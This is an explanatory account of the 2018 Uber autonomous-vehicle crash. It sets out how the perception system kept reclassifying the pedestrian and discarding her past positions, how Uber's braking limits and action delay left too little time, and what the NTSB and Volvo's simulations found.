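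Uber's system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted a path from the object's past positions and from a goal that depended on its class and location. For example, the system normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the system assumed they would stay where they were.

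The system didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their speed. But whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions, so it had no record of how the object had been moving.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
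| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
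| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Continues along the SUV's lane |

The system detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road. At 1.5 s before the impact, it planned to steer around her as if she would stay where she was. It did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 s before the impact.

By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent braking for false alarms. The system began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 s before the impact, and the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

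A much simpler forecast, extending the woman's past movement in a straight line, might have given enough warning. She was walking across the road, so it would probably have placed her in the SUV's lane several seconds earlier. At 2.6 s before impact, the SUV was still about 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within the system's own braking limits.

Road layout made this forecast worse because Uber's system treated it as a rule about where people go. The system gave no crossing goal to anyone outside a crosswalk, and it gave an object in a lane the goal of following that lane. These assumptions would be right for most of the objects a car meets, so average accuracy could have been high despite them. Road layout can improve predictions if it is used to adjust the probability of crossing, since people do cross more often at crosswalks.

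According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator in the driver's seat was distracted by her phone and not watching the road. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. The SUV had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.
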